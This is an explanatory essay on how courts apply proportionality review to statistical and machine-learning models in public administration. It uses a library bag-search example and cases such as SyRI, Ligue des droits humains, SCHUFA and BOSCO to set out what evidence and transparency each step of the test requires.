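# What model transparency would satisfy a court applying proportionality review

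## What proportionality review asks and what courts can be shown

Proportionality review is a test that many courts apply when a public body limits someone's rights. The court asks whether the limit has a lawful basis and a legitimate aim, whether it contributes to that aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the harm to rights (balancing). Judges developed the test for statutes, police powers and ministers' orders, and now also apply it to statistical and machine-learning models. In 2020, a court in The Hague used it to strike down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

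A judge can read a statute but may not be able to read the rule a model applies, because that rule may be encoded in a very large number of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand. The model's mistakes may also become visible only across many cases. The judge therefore depends on what the public body, the claimant and their experts can show about the model. How much they need to show depends on what the proportionality test requires.

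### The steps of the test

Suppose a town library is losing books to theft, and the council orders guards to search the bag of every visitor who leaves. A visitor sues because the search intrudes on her privacy.

The court first checks for a lawful basis, which means the council had the power to order searches and visitors could find out about the rule. The aim, preventing theft, is plainly legitimate. The court then considers suitability, which depends on whether thieves actually carry books out in bags. If they drop them from a back window, the searches contribute nothing. On necessity, the visitor might point out that magnetic tags and a gate would catch as many thefts without anyone opening a bag. Finally, the court weighs the benefit of the searches against the intrusion. Even if the searches work and nothing gentler would, the library may be saving five paperbacks a year while guards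 handle every visitor's medicines and letters.

The main legal texts put these questions differently. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Its second paragraph allows interference only if it is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several interests, including public safety, the economic well-being of the country and the prevention of crime. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) reproduces the paragraph in full. Courts derive the proportionality requirement from the word "necessary", as the paragraph does not use the word "proportionate".

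Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) does name the principle of proportionality. A limitation on a right must have a basis in law, be necessary, and either "genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, a requirement that Article 8 does not mention. Read literally, that requirement protects a core of each right that no gain can outweigh.

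British courts ask four questions from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, a 2013 case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to that objective? Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community? Lord Sumption, who set out these questions, noted that they overlap in practice because the same facts tend to bear on several of them. The bank won, and as the UK Supreme Court later recounted in *Shvidler*, the government could not explain why lesser measures were enough for other Iranian banks that posed the same risk.

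Canada's version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A statute presumed that anyone caught with narcotics meant to traffic in them, unless the accused proved otherwise. The court accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to override a right. But it found no rational connection between possessing a small amount and intending to sell it, so the law failed at suitability. The case is a useful comparison for risk models, which also infer something hidden about a person from what the state can observe, but use many variables instead of one.

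### Who must prove what, and how strictly

Under *Oakes*, the party defending the limit, normally the government, has the burden of proof. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to that section of the Canadian Charter, gives the standard as the balance of probabilities, and courts generally expect "cogent and persuasive" evidence. They require scientific or social-science evidence where it is available. Where that evidence is inconclusive, or nobody could produce it, reason and logic may be enough.

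Courts demand more evidence at some steps than at others. Canadian judges have called the suitability step "not particularly onerous", and the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may further the goal. For necessity, it should bring evidence of why it did not choose a less intrusive and equally effective measure. By the Department of Justice Canada's count, as of December 2024, only one measure had passed every earlier step in the Supreme Court of Canada and then failed at balancing. This suggests that most of the dispute in Canadian cases happens earlier, probably at necessity. The department advises officials to start collecting evidence while they are designing a policy and to keep monitoring its effects afterwards.

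Monitoring also matters because a court in Britain judges proportionality by the circumstances at the time it decides. The parties in *Shvidler* agreed that the court should consider all the evidence available at the hearing. A validation study from the year of a model's launch is weak evidence about the people the model scores five years later.

A less restrictive alternative counts only if the authority could use it, in the UK Supreme Court's words, "without compromising the achievement of that aim". A polite sign on the library door is less intrusive than any search, but the option of putting one up does not make searches unlawful. Without that condition, no limit on a right could survive, because doing nothing would always be less restrictive. Canadian law likewise does not require a government to accept a less effective option, but the alternative need not match the government's choice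 exactly. The Department of Justice Canada describes the test as whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". Bag searches might therefore be unlawful if a gate would catch nearly as many stolen books as the guards do. The result can depend heavily on how much lost effectiveness counts as compromising the aim, and neither formula specifies an amount.

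How closely the UK Supreme Court reviews a decision also depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference, and whether judges or the authority are better placed to decide, given their expertise and democratic accountability. In *Shvidler*, the government had frozen the assets of the businessman Eugene Shvidler a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The majority gave ministers a wide margin on whether sanctions would help to restrain Russia. It gave them no such margin on how the freeze affected Shvidler and his family, because judges can assess that evidence themselves. Judges disagree about how far this deference should go. Lord Leggatt's dissent exposed a sharp division over the judicial role, according to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025).

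Canadian courts defer more to the government when it is resolving conflicting social-science evidence or competing claims on resources, and generally less in criminal law, where the state is the individual's only opponent. A court could therefore treat a model that allocates welfare checks differently from one with identical statistics that supports prosecutions.

The margin can shrink if an authority defends a measure on grounds it never considered when it acted, because judges then lack its considered opinion and scrutinise the measure more closely. An agency that buys a model without assessing its effect on rights risks this closer scrutiny. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) describes how the UK Home Office relied on a US test provider's voice-recognition technology to identify cheating in English-language tests. The Home Office did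 not directly examine whether the technology was suitable and, according to the paper, mistakenly deported thousands of people.

American constitutional law has a similar test, called strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service (2025) defines it for free-speech cases as requiring the government to prove that a law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Like the *Oakes* test, it puts the burden on the government and examines both the law's aim and the alternatives. The main difference is that an American court first chooses a tier of scrutiny, which determines how strict the review will be. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a challenge to a Texas age-verification law for sexually explicit websites, the US Supreme Court majority chose intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive means. The definition of strict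 scrutiny also includes no separate final step in which the court weighs the law's benefits against its harms.

Due process is a different inquiry from proportionality review. The US Constitution forbids government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, and the procedural part of that guarantee concerns how the government decides, so courts consider whether the person had notice, a hearing and a chance to answer the evidence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges weigh the private interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. They can find the procedure adequate without asking whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim. *State v. Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of a risk score at his sentencing,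 was a due process case.

### The system and the single decision

The visitor to the library might complain that the council is not allowed to run bag searches at all, or she might accept the searches and complain that the guard treated her unlawfully, perhaps by searching her coat as well. The first complaint calls for evidence about the searches as a whole, such as how many thefts and searches there are and what other libraries do. The second calls for evidence about what happened to her that afternoon, because even excellent statistics would not show whether the guard exceeded the rules. A full account of her search, in turn, would not show whether the searches reduce theft.

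A sound general rule can survive proportionality review even if it fits one person badly. Northern Irish law allows many convictions to become "spent", meaning people no longer have to disclose them, but it permanently excludes the most serious category. In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application for Judicial Review by JR123*, decided in March 2025, a man in that category argued that the state owed him an individual assessment of whether he still posed a risk. The court held that the state may legislate by category, with bright lines and no individual review. Canadian law is similar at the suitability step, where the government succeeds if some applications of a law are rationally connected to its aim, even if others are not.

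Canadian courts apply *Oakes* to laws and *Doré v. Barreau du Québec* (2012) to discretionary decisions by officials. Under *Doré*, they ask whether the decision reflects a proportionate balance on its facts, and they accept any result within a reasonable range.

The two kinds of review can still overlap. Shvidler argued that ministers had to justify his own designation without counting the effect of the whole sanctions programme. The Court of Appeal rejected this because no individual designation could ever pass such a test. A public body that uses a model may likewise defend one intrusive check by citing what thousands of checks achieve together. Aggregate effects can also count against the public body. Menéndez González and Syrrakos argue that a focus on the particular claimant suits digital systems poorly, because their effects scale and the resulting harm may fall on whole groups.

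### Scores, thresholds and errors

Evidence about a system usually comes as statistics, which use a few recurring terms. Suppose the council stops searching everyone and gives the guards a checklist that assigns points for a large bag, a heavy coat in July, and hurrying. A visitor's total is the *score*. The guards search anyone with five points or more, and this cut-off is the *threshold*. The score ranks visitors, but the threshold, which someone at the council chose, determines who gets searched.

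In one week 1,000 visitors leave the library, 20 of them with a stolen book.

| | Searched | Not searched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a stolen book | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not carrying one | 88 | 892 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all visitors who have a stolen book (20 of 1,000, or 2%). The *hit rate*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of searched visitors who have one (12 of 100, or 12%). *Recall* is the share of thieves the checklist catches (12 of 20, or 60%). The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent visitors the guards search (88 of 980, or about 9%).

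These figures can support very different descriptions of the same checklist. Searching 100 people at random would turn up about two stolen books, so the checklist does six times better than that comparator (the alternative a model is measured against). But 88 of every 100 people searched using the checklist are innocent. The false positive rate of 9% sounds much milder because it is a share of the 980 innocent visitors rather than of the 100 people searched.

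Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the guards search 300 visitors and find 18 of the 20 books, recall rises to 90%, but the hit rate drops to 6% and the false positive rate climbs to about 29%. No calculation can determine which setting is right, because that depends on how bad a missed book is compared with a needless search.

Overall accuracy, the share of people a system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when the base rate is low. The checklist is right about 904 visitors in 1,000, while a guard who never searched anyone would be right about 980. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams makes a related point about cancer detection, where recall may be more important than accuracy because a missed case may matter more than a false alarm. The guards' search records yield only the hit rate, since the other figures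 require some knowledge of the people nobody searched.

### The kinds of transparency

Transparency has several meanings. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, use it to mean making information about a system's inner workings available for scrutiny, including how its makers developed, trained and deployed it. They add that this information need not be comprehensible. A public body could hand over millions of numerical settings without helping the judge understand the system.

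*Documentation* is the written record of the system's purpose, data, tests, and changes, and of the instructions to the staff who use it. For the library, this would include the checklist, the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold at five, and any log of searches. Without logs, nobody can later trace what the system did in a given case.

An explanation goes further and makes the system's workings understandable to someone. A *global explanation* covers how the system treats inputs in general, for instance that a large bag adds three points and a heavy coat two. Beaudouin and colleagues include a wide range of material in this category, from source code and training data to a plain overview, but they note that source code is of little use in many situations. A *local explanation* covers one output, for instance that a visitor scored five because she had a large bag and a heavy coat.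 The right level of detail depends on the audience, and an explanation that suits an auditor could overwhelm the person the system flagged.

*Audit evidence* consists of measurements of a system's behaviour, errors and effects, such as the table above, or the same table drawn up separately for men and women. It does not include an account of the system's reasoning, since an auditor can count how often a model errs without understanding why. Such measurements are needed even for a checklist that is easy to understand, because it may still fail to identify anyone it is meant to catch.

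The last kind, *interpretability output*, has no equivalent in the library example, because a points checklist has no hidden internal workings. A neural network, however, transforms its inputs through layers of internal calculations that its makers did not specify one by one. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "interpretability" as a synonym for explainability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word more narrowly, for attempts to explain a network through its internal parts. They produce claims that a particular part of the network represents or does a particular thing.

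## Establishing what the system is and how much it decides

A judge cannot assess whether a model works, or whether a less intrusive measure would suffice, until the parties have established what the model is. This is difficult because "the system" usually includes software, the records an agency feeds into it, a cut-off that somebody chose, and the routine officials follow when acting on the result. Each of these can change independently.

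### What a description has to fix

Suppose the library council lowers its threshold from five points to four in March. The checklist stays the same, but a hit rate from January no longer applies to the searches in June. A usable description has to cover at least the following.

| Item | What the public body should state | What a court cannot test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version scored the people in the case, and on what dates | Whether a test report concerns the same model |
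| Inputs | Every variable the model uses, and how it treats missing values | Whether it uses more personal data than it needs, or a stand-in for ethnicity or poverty |
| Data sources | Which files supply the values, how old they are and who corrects them | Whether wrong facts produced the claimant's score |
| Target variable | Which recorded outcome the model predicts | Whether predicting that outcome serves the law's aim |
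| Threshold | The cut-off, who set it and why | The error rates, and whether a higher cut-off would intrude on fewer people |
| Changes | Each retraining, new input or new cut-off, and who approved it | Whether the evidence is still current |
| Place in the decision | Who sees the score, when, and what they may do with it | How serious the interference is |

The target variable is the easiest item to get wrong. An agency may believe that its model predicts fraud when the training records show only which households inspectors visited and found to owe money. Some of those households made honest mistakes, and the records miss cheating households that inspectors never visited, so a model could match the records closely and still be poor at finding fraud.

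The last row also affects how strict the review will be, because a court cannot tell how deeply a measure intrudes without knowing what a score leads to.

### SyRI

The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because it would not supply such a description. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned 2014 rules that let public bodies pool their files to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. A foundation then linked their files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and checked the records against a risk model. It decoded the records of everyone the model flagged and sent them to an analysis unit in a government inspectorate, whose staff decided who was worth investigating.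 The authorities could keep a risk report on each of those people for up to two years without telling them. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including housing, debts, pensions and education, and the court found it hard to imagine personal data that they left out.

Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. They described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining. The state replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree", and that it was not self-learning and did not predict who might commit an offence.

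The court could not tell who was right because the state had withheld the risk model and its indicators, and had given the judges no other information that they could check objectively. The state argued that citizens who knew the model and indicators would adjust their behaviour. It explained in outline that each indicator earned points, rarer indicators earned more, and a total below a cut-off produced no hit. It also gave a few examples of suspicious discrepancies, such as someone who draws social assistance as a single person and a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple, but did not explain what verifiable information these examples were based on.

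Even the sketch leaves the model unclear. The state described it both as a decision tree, which puts a case through a sequence of questions, and as a points system, which adds up separate contributions. The state also told the court that the inspectorate had one validated model, while the explanatory memorandum to the rules mentioned two standard models. The minister had to evaluate the model in light of results and could adjust it, so a description that was correct at the hearing might soon have become outdated.

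The court assumed that nobody was using deep learning or data mining in SyRI at the time, because ministers had told parliament so. But it was reviewing the legislation, which did not rule out either.

The court accepted several of the state's arguments. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the need was pressing, given undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. When the claimants said that the SyRI projects had produced no results, the court answered that the state did not have to show in advance that the instrument worked. The court did not decide whether the rules were clear enough to count as a lawful basis. The state lost on fair balance, which the court examined together with necessity and proportionality in paragraphs 6.80 to 6.107.

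The secrecy of the model mattered in that balance partly because nobody outside could check how the decision tree worked. A person with a risk report therefore had little to argue against, and a person whose data had produced no hit could not know whether the authorities had been right to process it. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges had not seen the validation. The state also confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. The court could not assess whether anything neutralised that risk without seeing the indicators. The inspectorate's human check did not reassure the court enough, because the method of final selection was also secret.

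The missing description also weakened the state's case on data minimisation, the principle that an authority should process no more personal data than it needs. The court pointed out that whether a project needs a given file depends partly on the model and indicators. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a whole project before it began. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy impact of the legislation once, but it could not explain why it had not assessed each of the five projects that followed.

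The Hague District Court concluded that the legislation gave too little basis for finding the interference always proportionate, but it did not insist on publication of the model. It objected to the lack of insight into the model combined with the lack of legal safeguards that might compensate for it. This suggests that a state could keep some details confidential if, for example, an independent body examined the model beforehand. The court also refused to order disclosure of the models used in two projects, saying that the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure and that the illegality of the legislation did not oblige the state to hand over the models.

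The SyRI judgment decides little about machine learning as such. The court said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8, and it distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had exchanged limited data and used profiles with an objective justification. It did not hold that deep learning would be unlawful, or rule on the ban on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. SyRI is therefore strong authority against a system that nobody can inspect, but it offers little guidance on how a court should assess a learned model that the state has fully disclosed.

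### Passenger records and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that subject two years later in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case referred by Belgium's Constitutional Court. It concerned an EU directive on passenger name records, the information that airlines hold about bookings. Airlines must send the records of every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. Before the passengers arrive or depart, the unit automatically checks the records against databases and "pre-determined criteria". Staff must then review each hit individually before the unit may pass someone's details to the police or another authority.

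Unlike the judges in The Hague, the court had an error figure. According to a European Commission working document, individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing were false positives. But this figure combines database matches with matches against the criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked alone. It also depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. The court acknowledged that the system might miss dangerous passengers but gave no estimate of how many.

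The court held that errors on this scale made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because the processing had already identified passengers who presented a risk. It added that suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly. A system with a poor hit rate at the automated stage can therefore still be suitable if the authority can prove that a later stage catches the mistakes.

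The court still regarded the interference as serious, because the directive set up continuous and untargeted surveillance of everyone who flies. It upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. Units may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert. The offences must have an objective link to air travel, even if only an indirect one. A state may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat; otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. The criteria must not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage, even through neutral wording, and must take account of both exonerating and incriminating circumstances. Staff must review them regularly, partly to reduce false positives.

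Other conditions concerned evidence. Units must document all processing, including the human review. An affected person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that point. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the operation of the programs, neither of which the SyRI judges had access to. The claimant must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

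The court also held that the word "pre-determined" excludes artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It worried that if nobody could understand why a program had produced a match, the individual review might become pointless, and the person might lose the effective remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees, especially when trying to show discrimination.

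### Whether the objection reaches a frozen model

Developers can train a machine-learning model on past cases and then keep its numerical settings fixed until someone installs a new version. The objection to systems that rewrite their own criteria, as worded, does not apply to such a model. If named officials test and approve each version, a human reviews every change before it takes effect.

Some arguments support a wider reading of the ruling. The court put "machine learning" in brackets as though it were another name for self-learning systems, so a cautious agency might conclude that the whole technique is prohibited. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, identifies language in it aimed at limiting self-learning algorithms in the development of criteria. A frozen model does its learning during development, so on this view freezing it afterwards would not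 be enough, though a thorough human review of what the algorithm had learned might be.

A frozen neural network with millions of settings is as hard to follow as one that keeps updating itself. By contrast, staff can read a short points table, question an indicator and remove it, even if an algorithm chose the points. The judgment does not settle how to treat these cases, but the most plausible reading is probably that learned criteria are acceptable when people can state, review and explain them, and that an opaque model remains vulnerable to challenge even if it is frozen. The judgment's argument from "pre-determined" depends on the wording of one directive, whereas the argument from Article 47 could be raised wherever EU law applies.

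An agency that relies on having frozen its model should be able to prove that it did. It can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) whenever officials approve a version. An expert can then confirm that the file before the court is the one that scored the claimant, and run the claimant's stored data through it to see whether it produces the same score. The agency should also be able to prove that the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs stayed the same, since changing either can alter who gets flagged without changing the model's fingerprint. If the model falls under the passenger directive, the agency cannot freeze it indefinitely, because the directive requires regular review.

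### How much a score decides

Public bodies often defend a score by saying that it only supports an official, who makes the actual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, provides a legal test for that defence. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

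Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain how the score was calculated, because the agency would not be making a decision and the bank would generally not know.

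Whether a score counts as a decision depends on the facts. The German court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), this finding made the score a decision. The judgment sets no percentage, so a court faced with a refusal rate of 70% would have to decide for itself whether the bank draws strongly on the score.

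The test does not determine whether a system is proportionate, and a score can do harm even when the system falls short of the test. The court in The Hague declined to say whether SyRI involved automated decisions under the GDPR. It nevertheless considered a risk report's significant effect on private life in its review, even though authorities could not base enforcement on a report alone.

The simplest measure of reliance is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which officials depart from the score's recommendation. Reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the passenger system identified, while banks almost never overrode a bad SCHUFA credit score. An agency should report the rate separately for each direction, because officials may readily add people to a list but hardly ever remove anyone.

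Officials may rarely override a score because it is right or because they have stopped thinking about it. One way to find out is to give a random sample of files to officials who cannot see the score and compare their choices with those of colleagues who can. Another is to compare people just above and below the threshold. Suppose a person needs 60 points to be flagged, and officials investigate 5% of those who score 59 and 90% of those who score 60. People one point apart should be much alike in other respects, so nearly all of that gap comes from the flag. The time spent on each file is cruder evidence, but an official who clears a case in 20 seconds probably gave it little thought.

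Override rates can entirely miss the effect of ranking. An office with 10,000 benefit files might have enough inspectors for only 300 home visits and start at the top of a list sorted by score. The inspectors might close half of the 300 cases without action and seem very independent. But the score determined whom they visited, and the real threshold depends on how many visits the staff have time to make. To measure this effect, the office could have inspectors choose 300 files without seeing the score. If only 40 of those files are also in the top 300, the ranking has redirected 260 visits. For a claimant who objects to the visit itself, that number is a better measure of the model's role than what the inspectors did after they arrived.

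### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will eventually make much of this description compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits. A system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider must draw up technical documentation, which under Annex IV includes the system's purpose and version, its general logic, what it optimises for, the origin of the training data, the measures for human oversight, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups, and changes over the system's lifetime.

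In December 2026 a court cannot count on such a file existing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. A system whose type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date can remain exempt while its design stays the same, so whether the Act applies may depend on the version history. The 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A points scheme that officials wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act, and the Dutch state's account of SyRI could have placed SyRI in that category.

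Judges can still use Annex IV as a list of questions. An agency that cannot name its model's version or the source of its training data will struggle to show that a test report is relevant. But the documentation covers the provider's product and need not record the threshold an agency chose or how often its staff overrode the score, so the agency has to supply those details. The file also goes to regulators rather than to claimants. Under the 2026 regulation, public bodies that protect fundamental rights request it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. A court would have to rely on its own powers to order disclosure.

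Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer, the body that uses the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

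Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is not among the exceptions in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Its practical force is less certain because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed to December 2027, and until then an authority could argue that no system qualifies. If a claimant does obtain an explanation, it commits the authority to a written account of how the score affected the decision, which the court can compare with the override records.

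## Getting the evidence before the court

The agency, or the company that sold it the model, usually holds the version histories, test reports and override records. The person who wants to challenge the model may have only a letter announcing an inspection, which may not mention a model.

### Who has to produce the evidence, and when it has to exist

Since the agency has to justify limiting a right, missing evidence should count against the agency, as it did in the SyRI case. But the challenger first has to show that the model affected her and how seriously, and she may need the agency's records to do that.

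Courts differ in how they obtain those records from an agency. In English judicial review, the authority owes the court a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully and accurately how it reached its decision, including facts that hurt its case. The parties do not routinely exchange documents. In *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), a dispute about conditions on a parade, the House of Lords held that disclosure should not be automatic but is more likely to be needed in proportionality cases, because the judge has to look closely at the facts behind the decision. An agency can only be candid about what it has, so if its contract leaves the validation data with the supplier, it may have to ask the supplier for the evidence it needs to defend itself.

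A court cannot order an organisation to disclose a record that was never made. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that record-keeping should start when an organisation commissions a system and continue through design, the choice of training data, testing, individual decisions and their effects. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because staff never thought anyone would need the information. In the library, the council might have no note of why it set the threshold at five points, and an explanation of the checklist could not replace that note. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in an assumption behind its design. They also warn that an organisation can hide the relevant facts by disclosing too much information.

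### What officials must find out before relying on a tool

English law may require some of this evidence to exist before an official makes the first decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this argument on the *Tameside* case from the 1970s. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead and replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to help, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. He lost the case, in which Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

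Huq argues that when an AI tool materially influences a decision, the reasonable steps an official must take include checking whether the tool is suitable and reliable. How far the official must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The argument is most useful for tools that only advise, because Article 22C of the UK GDPR does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Since February 2026, that article has guaranteed people information, human intervention and a chance to contest significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

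The duty to inquire is limited because courts enforce it only through a rationality standard. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency that read only the sales brochure might fail this test, but one that read a single competent validation study from another city would probably pass, even if it would have been wiser to try the tool on its own claimants.

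Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where a tool puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a tool, the more its reliability matters to whether the decision is rational. Huq may be right, but each judge would still have to decide how much reliance is enough.

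The *Tameside* duty to inquire is separate from proportionality. An agency can commission a validation study after the claimant sues and use it at the hearing to defend the model as proportionate. But that study does not make up for a failure to inquire, because the duty concerns what the official had found out before deciding. The Home Office did not directly examine the voice-recognition technology, which looks like the sort of omission that would breach the duty.

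### Who may see it

A court can admit evidence from several levels of access to a model. The levels differ in what the evidence can prove and how much it costs the person suing.

| Level of access | Steps it can support | Cost to the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | Lawful basis and legitimate aim | Little money, but possibly years if the agency refuses |
| Disclosure to the parties | Suitability, through test reports; necessity, through records of the options the agency considered | Lawyers' time, and perhaps a promise of confidentiality |
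| Access for a party's expert | Suitability, necessity and balancing, through new tests on the model and data | The expert's fees, often the largest expense |
| Court-appointed expert | The same steps, as far as the court's instructions reach | Less money at the start, but less control over the questions |
| Inspection by the judge alone | Single facts that a judge can check unaided | No chance to answer what the judge has read |

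Even a public description can be hard to get. French law requires public bodies to say when a decision about an individual is based on an algorithm, and to supply the algorithm's rules and main characteristics on request. In *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tested this and related rights by requesting information about 14 public and private algorithms, from a metro turnstile to a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Only six requests received a substantive reply. Five were refusals, and in the sixth the state employment service sent the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a refusal rate. Ducros and colleagues also found only two relevant judgments on source code between June 2022 and August 2024, which suggests that very few people take refusals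 to court.

Public bodies that refuse requests for information about a model often say that people would game the system, or that answering would take too much of their officials' time. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, points out that under EU law a restriction on access must itself be necessary and proportionate. The gaming argument is much weaker for inputs that claimants cannot change, such as their age.

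### BOSCO and the source code

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest ordinary court, applied this kind of review to the government's reasons for secrecy. The case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details and must follow the green or red flag that BOSCO returns. Rejected applicants normally aren't told why.

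Civio, the watchdog foundation that brought the case, first asked for the source code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The foundation won the case in September 2025.

The government opposed disclosing the source code on grounds of copyright and security. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO but gave this little weight, because copyright mainly rewards investment in a market, and the state had created this program for a public task. Conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking could reduce any remaining risk. On security, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reported that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more severe. The judges answered that if such a general risk were enough to refuse access,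 nobody could ever obtain source code. The lower courts had accepted the risk without weighing it against the public interest in access, and the government had not described the specific danger well enough.

The court also held that a functional explanation of BOSCO was insufficient, because only the code would allow an exact check of whether the program followed the legal rules. The foundation said it had already found mistakes in how BOSCO treated widows, and a mistake of that kind recurs in every similar application.

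The BOSCO case concerned access to information about rules written by people. BOSCO's code translates regulations into instructions, so a reader can compare the two, which is directly relevant to lawful basis. The source code of a learned model may show only how the program trains and applies its numerical settings, which are stored in another file. A claimant could have both files and still not know whether the model detects fraud.

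Civio says that the ruling applies to any algorithm that public bodies use and that affects citizens, but the court was more cautious. It said that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, and it gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions automatically and without giving reasons, and that no independent body supervised such programs. An agency could argue that its case is different if its model only advises staff and it has let an outside body test the model.

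### Experts, and the judge alone

Source code is most useful to someone who can run it. A party's own expert can re-score past cases, count errors by group and build a simpler model for comparison, so expert access can support more of the review than documents can. The challenger pays for this unless legal aid, a union or a campaign group does.

Judges in many countries can appoint their own expert, who can receive files the agency will not show the claimant and report the results to both sides. This works well for questions with measurable answers, such as the model's hit rate on last year's cases. But if the court instructs the expert to assess only the model's accuracy, nobody will test whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and the court may have no evidence for the necessity step. The wording of the instructions is therefore worth contesting.

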